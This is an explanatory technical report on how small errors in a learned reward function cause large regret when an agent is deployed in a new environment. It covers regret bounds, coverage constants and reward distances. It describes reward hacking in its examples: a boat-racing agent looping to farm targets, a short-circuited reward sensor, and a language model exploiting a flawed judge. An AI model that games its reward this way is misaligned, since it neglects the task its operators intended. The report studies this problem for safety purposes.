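# Why small errors in a learned reward can cause large losses in an unknown environment

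## Rewards, environments and regret

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. A reward function defines the task by assigning a number to each thing that can happen. For many tasks nobody can write this function down, so engineers infer one from examples or judgements of good behaviour and train the agent on it. The inferred function will contain errors. The harm they do depends partly on their size and partly on the agent's environment, which determines which errors the agent encounters and what else it could have done. The same reward function can therefore produce excellent behaviour in one environment and very poor behaviour in another.

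### The Markov decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function τ, a starting-state distribution μ₀, a reward function R and a discount γ. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a, and the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on s and a, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for making it. The discount is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

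In this report, "environment" means the transition function together with the distribution of starting states. It excludes the reward because the report is about what happens when either the environment or the reward changes and the other stays the same.

A policy π is a rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, and the return of that trajectory is its discounted total reward:

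R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Most environments are partly random, so a policy's score is its expected return, J(π). An optimal policy has the highest possible J(π).

There is another way to write J(π), and it is the more useful one here. Count how often the policy makes each transition, giving a visit at time t the weight γᵗ:

η(s, a, s′) = Σ γᵗ · P(the transition at time t is (s, a, s′))

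The collection of these counts is the policy's occupancy measure. (Some works use state-action pairs instead of full transitions, or rescale the counts to add up to one.) As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, it removes the recursive structure from the expected return. What remains is a plain weighted sum over transitions:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′), or η · R for short.

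The reward function supplies one factor. The other comes from the policy and the environment, and R appears nowhere in it.

R is the true reward, which specifies what people want, and R̂ is the learned reward, which engineers infer from data and the agent optimises. For any policy, the expected return under R̂ differs from the expected return under R by exactly η · (R̂ − R), so an error on a transition that the policy never makes contributes nothing. If γ = 0.9 and R̂ has an error of 0.1 on a single transition, the error shifts the return by 0.1 when the agent makes that transition once, at the start. With the same reward functions in an environment where the agent repeats the transition forever, the shift is 1, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

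*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring how far apart two rewards are, gives a geometric picture of this. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and optimising it means finding a point in the polytope that lies as far as possible in that direction. A new environment has a different polytope, with corners in other places, but the reward's direction stays the same.

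### Learned rewards and what their errors cost

People sometimes write the reward by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulated walking task whose reward combined a bonus for staying upright, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for effort. But a hand-written reward is easy to get wrong in ways that the designer notices only afterwards. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) compares the problem to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. For some tasks, writing the reward by hand is impractical. Even putting a peg into a hole usually requires a learned reward when the robot has only camera images to go on, according to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020).

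The two most common kinds of data are demonstrations and comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates the task and an algorithm looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. With comparisons, a person looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. In the usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, the chance of picking a stretch is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The algorithm adjusts R̂ until the predicted choices match the real ones. Developers of language models use human rankings of answers in much the same way.

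Neither source fully determines the reward, and more data will not always help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If two rewards would lead an expert to behave identically, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Whether this matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. If all the candidate rewards lead to the same policy, any of them will do.

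The regret from using a wrong reward R̂ is the true return that the agent loses by following the policy that is best under R̂ instead of the policy that is best under the true reward R. True return is the return under R in the environment where the agent acts. Relative regret is the regret divided by the gap between the best and worst true returns that any policy could get in that environment, so it runs from 0 to 1.

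Suppose that true returns in one environment range from 0 to 10, and the agent gets 9. The regret is 1 and the relative regret is 0.1. In a second environment returns range from 0 to 1, and the agent gets 0. The regret is 1 again, but the relative regret is also 1, since no policy could have done worse. (If every policy earns the same return, nothing was at stake and the ratio has no meaning.)

Skalse and colleagues argue in *STARC* that a guarantee should be about relative regret, because the size of absolute regret depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by a thousand, absolute regret also grows a thousandfold, although the agent behaves exactly as before. They also count a loss as large if it takes up nearly all of the available return, even if it is small compared with the numbers in the reward function. Relative regret seems right as a measure of how well the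 agent did its job. Absolute regret is still useful where the units have a fixed meaning, such as money, because an operator may be content to know that the loss will stay under a certain sum, whatever share of the available return that is. The distinction matters later because a bound on absolute regret exists for every environment, while a bound on relative regret does not.

Skalse and colleagues also widen the definition to cover agents that optimise imperfectly. They take any two policies where the second scores at least as well as the first under the learned reward, and consider how much true return an agent could lose by switching from the first to the second. Comparing two optimal policies is then a special case.

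### Changes to a reward that make no difference

The sum of squared differences between a learned reward and the true one, taken over all transitions, can badly overstate or understate how much the error matters. It is large for R and 1000R, which rank all policies identically, and very small for 0.001R and −0.001R, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. A sensible measure has to ignore the differences that cannot affect behaviour, so it helps to know exactly which ones those are.

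Positive scaling is the simplest case. If R̂ = λR for some λ > 0, every policy's return is multiplied by λ, so the best policy stays the best in every environment.

The other change that is safe everywhere is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. Along a trajectory the added terms are

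γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Each positive term cancels against a negative one in the next step. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term goes to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The expected return of every policy changes by the same amount, so the order of the policies and the gaps between them stay the same. In slides for their paper, Gleave and colleagues describe shaping as moving reward in time, so that the agent gets some of its reward earlier or later but no more of it overall. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in all states.

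The cancellation did not depend on the transition function, so shaping is harmless under any dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other term added to the reward may change the best policy unless the designer can assume something further about the MDP. They traced some well-known faults in reinforcement learning to bonuses of this kind, which designers had added to speed up training.

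When the environment is fixed, the reward can change in more ways without affecting which policies are best. Suppose that action a in state s leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and that the true reward is 10 for landing in x and 0 for landing in y. A learned reward that swaps these values still gives the action an average reward of 5, so no policy's expected return changes. This is an example of next-state redistribution, which is any change to the rewards across next states that keeps their mean the same for every state and action under the environment's transition function. It includes any change to the rewards for impossible transitions, since a transition with probability zero adds nothing to the mean.

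If the dynamics shift so that the action always leads to y, the true reward for taking it is 0 and the learned reward is 10. An error that was invisible in the old environment now makes a worthless action look excellent. In their work on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that only redistributes the true one under the old dynamics can have any expected value under the new dynamics, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. This result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, because redistribution cannot change a reward that depends only on the state and action.

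In a single environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. A reward distance, meaning a number for how far apart two reward functions are, should therefore be zero for some pairs of different functions. This makes it a pseudometric, since a metric is zero only between a function and itself. Whether the distance should ignore redistribution is harder to settle, because that depends on whether the dynamics will stay the same.

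### Rollout evaluation

Most researchers have judged learned rewards by rollout evaluation, without computing a distance between reward functions. They train a policy on the learned reward, run it, and score the runs (rollouts) with the true reward, or inspect them by eye if no true reward is available. The advantage of this method is that it evaluates behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about.

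The method is also slow. In a simple control task, Gleave and colleagues needed a little over four hours for three training runs. A bad score is hard to interpret too, because the reward may be fine and the training algorithm may have failed to optimise it. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) also criticise the method for mixing up faults in the reward with faults in the policy search.

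A good score can also be misleading, and this is the more serious problem for deployment. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the rollouts look perfect. If conditions change and A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

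Suppose an agent makes one move, to A, B or C, and then stops. The true rewards for arriving there are 10, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 10, 1 and 2, so the only error is in the reward for C. In the training environment, where the engineers learned and tested the reward, the agent chooses A and its regret is zero. In the deployment environment, where the agent is used, A is missing, so it chooses C and gets 0 when it could have had 1 from B. This regret of 1 is a tenth of the difference between the best and worst true rewards in training, but the relative regret is 1 because the true rewards of B and C differ by only 1.

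The two rewards disagree even in the training environment, since a policy of going to C is worse there than a policy of going to B. Rollout evaluation misses this because it examines only the highest-scoring policy, which never enters C, so the error there is multiplied by an occupancy of zero. A second test environment would expose the mistake only if it happened to close off A. *STARC* notes that checking the learned reward against held-out data has a similar weakness, because the check covers only the kind of data in the test set, and an agent that optimises the reward will go outside it.

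Comparing the reward functions directly would have caught the error at C. But someone about to deploy an agent wants to know what a given distance between the reward functions guarantees about the agent's performance in an unknown environment.

Researchers have taken four approaches to this problem. The EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues ignores dynamics and bounds absolute regret in every environment, but the bound contains a multiplier that can be very large. DARD, from Wulfe and colleagues, and the STARC metrics include the dynamics of a known environment in the distance, which lets STARC bound relative regret in that environment. A third approach is to specify a family of environments that must include the deployment environment, and to guarantee performance in the worst of them. The fourth is to accept that nobody can certify the reward, and to limit how hard the agent optimises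 it.

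## How an environment turns a small reward error into a large loss

Suppose that engineers have checked every transition and found that the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01. Engineers can rarely establish this much, and it does limit the loss in every environment. The loss can still be large because the errors add up over the agent's many actions, and because a loss that is trivial in one environment can amount to all the achievable reward in another. If the engineers know only that the error is small on average, the agent may also spend all its time on the few transitions where the learned reward is badly wrong.

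### Errors that add up over time

Let ε be the largest error, so that R and R̂ differ by at most ε on any transition. The agent makes one transition per step, and an error t steps ahead counts with weight γᵗ. The errors can therefore shift the expected return of a policy by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy in every environment, which is why the transition function does not appear in the result. This sum works like a time horizon. If an episode ended with probability 1 − γ after each step, it would last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

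A bound on regret follows in one more step. Let π* be the best policy under R and π̂ the best under R̂, and write J and Ĵ for expected return under R and R̂. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first and last brackets are each the difference between a single policy's returns under the true and learned rewards, so neither can exceed ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is zero or negative because no policy has a higher return than π̂ under R̂. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues prove the same bound for their wider definition of regret, so the bound also holds for an agent that optimises imperfectly. The factor of 2 arises because R̂ may overestimate the return of the policy the agent follows and underestimate the return of the one it passes over.

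An environment can cause a loss almost this large. Suppose an agent earns nothing on its first step, which takes it to either X or Y, where it then stays forever. Each step in X has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 0.01. Each step in Y has a true reward of 0.019 and a learned reward of 0.009. The learned reward is 0.01 too high in X and 0.01 too low in Y, which makes X look slightly better. The agent goes to X and earns nothing, when in Y it would have earned 0.019 × γ/(1 − γ).

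| Discount γ | 1/(1 − γ) | True return lost | Bound, 2ε/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 18.98 | 20 |

The small gap between the last two columns comes from the first step, which gives no reward, and from the margin of 0.001 by which X wins. Both effects can be made arbitrarily small, so no bound lower than 2ε/(1 − γ) holds without assumptions about the environment.

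In this environment, a higher γ raises both the loss and the stakes. The relative regret is 1 in every row because X is the worst choice available and Y is the best. In other environments, accumulation changes what the agent does. For example, an agent might choose between a single prize, worth 1 under both reward functions, and a loop with a true reward of 0 per step and a learned reward of 0.02. In the training environment, the episode has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step in the loop. With γ = 0.99, the learned return of the loop is 0.02/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.18, so the agent takes the prize. The deployment environment has the same rewards and discount, but the loop never ends. Its learned return is now 2, so the agent stays in the loop and never collects the prize.

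The bound can also be much larger than the actual regret. If R̂ is R plus 5 on every transition, ε is 5 and the bound at γ = 0.99 is 1,000, but the regret is zero because adding a constant is a form of potential shaping. To get a useful bound, one has to remove such differences before measuring ε.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the series ε + ε + ε + … has no finite sum. An agent that stays in X forever loses 0.019 per step, so its total loss grows without bound. If every episode has a fixed length of T steps, each policy's return can be off by at most εT, and the regret is at most 2εT. Gleave and colleagues assume γ < 1 but note that their results extend to undiscounted problems under conditions that keep the returns finite.

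Another common way to deal with endless tasks is to score a policy by its average reward per step. The errors can then shift a score by at most ε, so the regret is at most 2ε per step in every environment. The total loss to whoever runs the agent still grows with the number of steps. A loss of 0.019 per step comes to 19,000 over a million steps.

### When the best option disappears

Suppose the agent can also go to a third place, Z, where each step is worth 1 under both reward functions. With γ = 0.99, going to Z and staying there returns 99. X returns only 0.99 under the learned reward, so the agent goes to Z and has zero regret. If the deployment environment lacks Z, the agent goes to X and gets a true return of 0 instead of the 1.88 available in Y. This is the largest possible regret in that environment, even though neither reward function has changed.

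The bound on regret is 2 in both environments, but it is much more informative in the first. With Z present, the best and worst true returns are 99 apart, so a regret of at most 2 means a relative regret of at most about 2%. Without Z, they are only 1.88 apart, so the bound holds even if the agent gets the worst possible return.

In the earlier example with A, B and C, the reward for C was wrong by 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Here the errors are only 1% of the reward scale, and the outcome is just as bad. Errors of up to ε can reverse the order of any two options whose true rewards differ by less than 2ε. In training, the reversal can go unnoticed if a third option is far better than both, as A was.

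Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends delivering parcels. When there is nothing to deliver, much smaller rewards determine whether it waits in its dock or in a corridor where it blocks people. During training there are always parcels, and the robot behaves perfectly. On the first day without parcels, it parks in the corridor.

How much this loss matters depends on what the rewards represent. If they are sums of money, a loss of 1.88 is minor compared with the 99 that disappeared along with Z. But designers often give the main task a large reward just to make sure the agent does it. The other rewards can then be small even when the choices they affect are important.

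The regret can be large even when Z is still reachable. Suppose that an attempt to reach Z succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent somewhere worthless for good. The attempt has an expected return of 99p under both reward functions. As long as p is above 0.019, trying for Z is the best choice, and the agent makes it. Between 0.019 and 0.01, the agent keeps trying for Z when it should go to Y, and its regret rises gradually from 0 to 0.89 as p falls. Just below 0.01, it switches to X, and the regret jumps to 1.88. Tests at p = 0.5, or even at p = 0.02, would have shown no regret.

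### When the agent can repeat a rare error

A learned reward can also be right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. An environment with 50 states and 4 actions has 50 × 4 × 50 = 10,000 possible transitions. Suppose the learned reward is right on 9,999 of them, but is 1 on the last one when the true reward is 0. The average error over all transitions is 0.0001.

If the agent made all transitions equally often, this mistake would shift its return by only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 at γ = 0.99. But an agent that optimises R̂ looks for transitions with a high learned reward, including the overrated one. Suppose this transition leads back to the state it started from, so the agent can repeat it, and the best alternative has a true reward of 0.9 per step. Under the learned reward, repeating the transition returns 100 and the alternative returns 90. The agent therefore repeats the worthless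 transition forever and loses 90 in true return, which is 9,000 times the 0.01 calculated for equally frequent transitions.

The same mistake does no harm in an environment where the action produces that transition only half the time and otherwise earns nothing. The learned reward for the action then averages 0.5, so the agent chooses the alternative and its regret is zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) discusses a real case of this kind, an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. In the paper's schematic version, the score matches the true reward on most routes and differs from it only in the loop. Gleave and colleagues built a similar artificial reward, called Mirage, with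 its error where random exploration rarely reaches.

#### The coverage constant

Bounding regret from an average error requires knowing how heavily the agent can concentrate on particular transitions. The average is weighted by the coverage distribution D, which gives each transition a probability. In the example, D is uniform, so each transition has probability 1/10,000.

Gleave and colleagues measure the concentration with a coverage constant K. It is the smallest number for which, at every time step and under both π* and π̂, the probability of each transition is at most K times its probability under D. In the example, the agent makes the bad transition with probability 1 at every step, so K = 10,000.

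The regret bound then follows much as before. At any one time step, the expected error that a policy meets is at most K times the average error under D. Summing over time with the discount multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ), and the argument with three brackets doubles it:

regret ≤ 2K/(1 − γ) × average error.

With the numbers above, the bound is 2 × 10,000 × 100 × 0.0001 = 200, while the actual loss is 90. The bound allows for errors in the returns of both policies, but the alternative's return under R̂ was correct.

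K is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the transitions of both policies follow D at every step. The average error can then replace ε in the earlier bound. When D is uniform over a finite set of transitions, K is at most the number of transitions, because no probability exceeds 1. That number grows with the square of the number of states, and reaches 10 million with 1,000 states and 10 actions. If D gives zero probability to a transition that the agent makes, no finite K exists, and the average error doesn't reflect the reward error there. The regret theorem for EPIC depends on the same constant.

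This K can be larger than necessary because it is calculated from each time step separately. Suppose the agent can make the bad transition only once, on its first step. K is still 10,000, although the mistake now adds only 1 to the learned return. A tighter version compares D with the policy's occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to 1. At γ = 0.99, the bad transition then makes up only 1% of the total, so the constant falls to 100. If the agent repeats the transition forever, both versions give 10,000.

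Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, use almost the same quantity, which they call the concentrability coefficient. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of a policy's occupancy to the data distribution. Its importance there suggests that the dependence on K is more than a by-product of one proof. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues showed in 2021 that a finite coefficient for the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient for offline learning. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee that it will improve on the policy that produced the data.

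The coefficient is also hard to determine. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute it exactly from data, because its definition refers to the unknown optimal policy, so practitioners rely on approximate diagnostics. The difficulty is greater for a learned reward, because K has to cover π̂ as well as π*, and both policies depend on a deployment environment that the engineers may never have seen.

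#### Two wrong rewards among many

Everitt and colleagues proved that a few errors can be disastrous even under conditions they chose to make the task easy. Their construction has n states where the observed reward may be wrong, with values between 1/n and 1. The agent can move to any of these states in one step and stay as long as it likes, and many of them have high rewards. At most two of the observed rewards are wrong.

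An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state with the highest observed reward. In the worst case, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest true reward. With n states and no discounting, the agent then loses 1 − 1/n per step in the long run. For n = 100, the loss is 0.99 per step, although the average error across the states is only about 0.02.

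Freedom of movement was meant to help the agent by keeping it from getting stuck, but it also lets the agent reach the overrated state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues found that a more careful agent, which treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, can do just as badly because it cannot tell from its observations which two rewards are wrong.

### Worst-case error and average error

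We now have two bounds that hold in any environment. The first requires knowing ε, the worst error on any transition, while the second requires only an average error but multiplies it by K. On a finite set of N transitions, the worst error is at most N times the uniform average, so when N is large, the worst error can be large even if the average is small.

Engineers can usually control only the average error. A learning algorithm adjusts R̂ to reduce its average error on the training data, and a test on held-out data also estimates an average. Neither procedure limits the error at any particular point. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives an example of a neural network trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. If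 that function had been a reward, the bound on regret at γ = 0.99 would have been 38 using the largest error and 0.56 using the average error with K = 1.

More data shrinks the average error much faster than it shrinks the largest error. Berner and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of samples that any algorithm needs to guarantee a small error everywhere, when it knows only that the target is a neural network of a given size. The limit holds even if the algorithm chooses its sample points, and it grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the network. For 15 inputs, 7 layers, coefficients of at most 2 and a permitted error of 1/1024, it exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The number of samples needed for a small average error (strictly, a root-mean-square error) grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

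This result is about the hardest target in a large class, and real reward functions may be much easier to learn. Berner and colleagues note that the problem can become tractable if we know more about the target, for example that a polynomial approximates it well. In a small environment, engineers could check every transition. When the reward takes camera images or text as input, they have no such knowledge of the target and can't check every transition, so they can't get a guarantee based on ε.

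Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the true reward always lies within ε of the observed one, but rejected this because all of their examples violate it. The boat's loop had a high score but no true value. In another example, water in a shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then reads the maximum even though the shower has no true value. Errors like these are very large but rare, so the average error can still be small.

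The same problem arises when developers train a language model to score well with an automated judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a single choice among possible outputs. In its model, training multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × judge's score) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. The paper's bound on regret is proportional to an average squared error times a coverage factor that plays the same role as K.

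The paper's example has one good output, whose true reward is 0, and many bad ones, whose true reward is −1. The judge correctly gives the good output a score of 0 but gives the bad ones a positive score. Suppose this score is 1, and the original model produces a bad output once in a thousand times, spread evenly over 1,000 different bad outputs. The judge's average error on the model's outputs is then only 0.002, but with β = 10, the trained model produces a bad output about 96% of the time.

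Checking typical outputs is a very slow way to discover the problem. Suppose experts label a million outputs from the original model, and the developers correct the judge on exactly those outputs. About 370 of the 1,000 bad outputs will be missing from this sample. After training against the corrected judge, the model still produces one of the missing outputs about 89% of the time.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that about 20,000 labels would suffice, with 95% probability, if the developers used a different method to choose which outputs to label. Their method favours outputs that could become likely after training against some judge close to the current one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary sampling, because a retrained judge would normally extend a correction to similar outputs, which the model in this case doesn't allow. The comparison is fairer when the bad outputs have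 little in common.

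## Why no distance guarantees performance in every environment

If engineers know the largest error ε in a learned reward, they know an agent can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return in any environment. Two other guarantees would often be more useful, but neither is available when the deployment environment could be anything. Engineers can't guarantee that the agent will achieve a certain share of the possible return, even if the learned reward is almost exactly right. They also can't guarantee that a reward that worked perfectly in training will work tolerably well elsewhere, because a reward can have enormous errors and still produce good performance in training.

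### Relative regret is all or nothing

In one simple environment, an agent begins in a start state, takes one action and lands in one of several other states, where it stays forever. The reward at each step depends only on the state the agent enters, so a state with reward r gives a total return of r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An action can lead to different states with different probabilities, so choosing an action amounts to choosing a lottery with states as prizes. The agent picks the lottery with the highest expected reward per step.

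Two ways of valuing the prizes rank all lotteries identically only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other, meaning that R̂ = aR + b with a > 0. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such transformation. Skalse and colleagues cite this theorem from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 work.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) contains a short proof that if two rewards rank all policies alike, the expected reward under one is a straight-line function of the expected reward under the other. Because the rankings match, the function must be increasing. Mixing two policies in some proportion mixes both expected rewards in that same proportion, so the function must also preserve mixtures, and the only increasing functions that do so are straight lines.

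When the rewards are not related in this way, a short calculation finds two lotteries on which they disagree. Write each reward as a list of numbers, one per state, and assume that neither list is constant. Subtract its average from each list and rescale it so that the squares add up to 1. Call the results u (true) and û (learned), and let d = u − û. Then

u · d = 1 − u · û and û · d = u · û − 1.

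If the two lists differ, u · û is below 1, so the first number is positive and the second is negative. The entries of d add up to zero. Its positive entries, rescaled to sum to 1, form one lottery. Its negative entries, with their signs reversed and the same rescaling, form another. The first lottery is better under the true reward, and the second is better under the learned reward.

Now take an environment in which these two lotteries are the only options. (If the agent has more than two actions, the others can duplicate these.) The agent chooses the second lottery and gets the worst return any policy could get, so its relative regret is 1. This environment is adversarial for the two rewards, meaning that it makes the loss as large as possible, whether or not anyone designed it to.

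Suppose that three states have true values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and learned values of 0, 0.51 and 1. An environment could offer the agent a choice between the middle state for certain and a gamble with a 50.5% chance of the top state and a 49.5% chance of the bottom one. The gamble is better, because its true value is 0.505 per step and the middle state's is 0.5. Under the learned reward, the gamble is still worth 0.505 but the middle state is worth 0.51, so the agent chooses the middle state.

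Making the learned reward more accurate doesn't help, because a slightly different gamble catches the smaller error.

| Learned value of middle state | Chance of top state | True return lost at γ = 0.99 | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50.5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.501 | 50.05% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.5001 | 50.005% | 0.005 | 1 |

The loss shrinks with the error, as the bound on absolute regret requires. But the difference between the two options shrinks just as fast, and the agent still loses all of it.

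For rewards on the prize states, the worst relative regret over all these environments is therefore 0 if the learned reward is a positive affine transformation of the true one, and 1 otherwise. Relative regret is at most 1 by definition, so in the second case even a very small distance between the two rewards gives no tighter bound that holds in every environment.

#### What the argument assumes

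The derivation is elementary, but it assumes that the agent optimises exactly. An agent that chose at random between two nearly equal options would have a relative regret of about one half. The derivation also assumes that environments can have any transition probabilities, including 50.005%.

The same failure can occur in a deterministic environment. Suppose one action leads to the middle state forever, and another leads to a path that alternates forever between the top and bottom states, starting at the top. At γ = 0.99, the alternating path has a true return of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50.25, and the middle state has a true return of 50. With a learned value of 0.51, the middle state appears to return 51, so the agent goes there and its relative regret is again 1.

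A smaller error does help here, though. With a learned value of 0.501, the middle state appears to return 50.1, and the agent correctly chooses the alternating path. A fixed number of states and actions allows only finitely many deterministic environments, so for a given true reward, the gap between the best policy and the next best has a minimum across all of them. Once 2ε/(1 − γ) is below that minimum, the agent makes no mistakes in any of them. The all-or-nothing result arises because probabilities can be adjusted as finely as the error requires.

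An environment picked at random will rarely be the worst one. If the chance of the top state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, the learned value of 0.51 causes a mistake only when that chance is between 50% and 51%. The average relative regret is then 0.01, or 0.001 if the learned value is 0.501. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the average regret in this family of environments, but not the worst-case regret.

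A guarantee also becomes possible if the best and worst true returns always differ by at least some fixed G > 0. Relative regret is then at most 2ε/((1 − γ)G). So the argument rules out a percentage guarantee only when the guarantee must cover every environment, including those where the agent's actions barely affect the true return.

### A perfect record in training

In the first argument, the engineers knew that the learned reward was nearly right everywhere. In practice, they only have evidence from a training environment. Suppose they have the best possible evidence, and know that the learned reward gives every policy exactly the right expected return there, which rollout evaluation could never establish.

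Next-state redistribution can still hide large errors. Suppose an action leads to state u or state v with equal chance. The true reward is 1 in either case, and the learned reward is 101 for u and −99 for v, which also averages 1. In deployment, the action always leads to v. Its true reward is still 1 but its learned reward is −99, so the agent will choose an alternative worth 0 instead. If the learned values were swapped, the action would appear to be worth 101, and the agent would prefer it to an alternative with a true reward of 50.

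Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that redistribution can produce any expected reward wherever the dynamics have changed. Let τ₁ be the training dynamics, τ₂ the deployment dynamics and r(s, a) any target value for the expected learned reward in deployment. The proof deals with one state and action at a time. The unknowns are the values R̂(s, a, s′), one for each next state s′, and they have to satisfy two linear equations, the first for training and the second for deployment:

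Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) R̂(s, a, s′) = Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

Σ τ₂(s′ | s, a) R̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a)

Two such equations can conflict only if the coefficients in one are a multiple of those in the other. Both sets of coefficients are probabilities that add up to 1, so the multiple would have to be 1 and the two distributions would be the same. The distributions differ, so a solution exists. In the example, the first equation requires the values for u and v to add up to 2, and the second can set the value for v to any number.

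If the dynamics change for every state and action, the targets can be the true expected rewards with their signs reversed. The agent then pursues the lowest possible return in the deployment environment, even though it performed perfectly in training. This result is stronger than the first argument because it also rules out any useful limit on absolute regret, which can be as large as the difference between the best and worst returns possible in the new environment.

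The result is consistent with the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ). The largest error in the example, ε, is 100, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000. But the engineers could not have learned from the training returns that ε was 100 and not 0.

#### Small changes in the dynamics

A limit on the size of the learned rewards limits the mistake that a small change in the environment can cause at each step. Suppose that the action leads to v 51% of the time in deployment, up from 50%. With learned rewards of 101 for u and −99 for v, its expected learned reward is now −1, which is wrong by 2. To get the earlier value of −99, the learned rewards would have to be 5,001 for u and −4,999 for v. The smaller the change in the dynamics, the larger the hidden errors have to be to cause the same mistake.

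That limit is much less helpful if the data show only which actions are best, not by how much. Dividing the last pair of learned rewards by 5,000 gives 1.0002 and −0.9998. If the alternative is worth 0, the action is still the better choice in training, with an expected learned reward of 0.0002. When the chance of v rises from 50% to 51%, the expected learned reward falls to about −0.02, and the agent refuses an action that is truly worth 1, even though neither learned reward exceeds 1.0002 in size.

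Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to end up directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The same happens in the other three directions. In deployment the floor is dry and every move goes straight.

The following numbers fit their description. The true reward is 1 for any move that ends further right, −1 for any that ends further left, and 0 for straight up or down. The learned reward is −1 for straight right, 2 for each right diagonal, 1 for straight left, −2 for each left diagonal, and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average learned reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, which matches the true reward, and the averages for the other three actions match too. On the dry floor there are no diagonal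 moves, so the learned reward is −1 for going right and 1 for going left, and the agent always goes left.

#### Which data leave the errors hidden

The argument applies to any data that depend on the reward only through the expected reward of each action. This includes demonstrations under all the usual models of an expert. The expert may always choose the best action, choose better actions more often than worse ones, or give up some reward for more varied behaviour. In each case the choices depend on the expected return from each action, which redistribution doesn't change. Even unlimited demonstrations in one environment therefore can't distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of 101 and −99.

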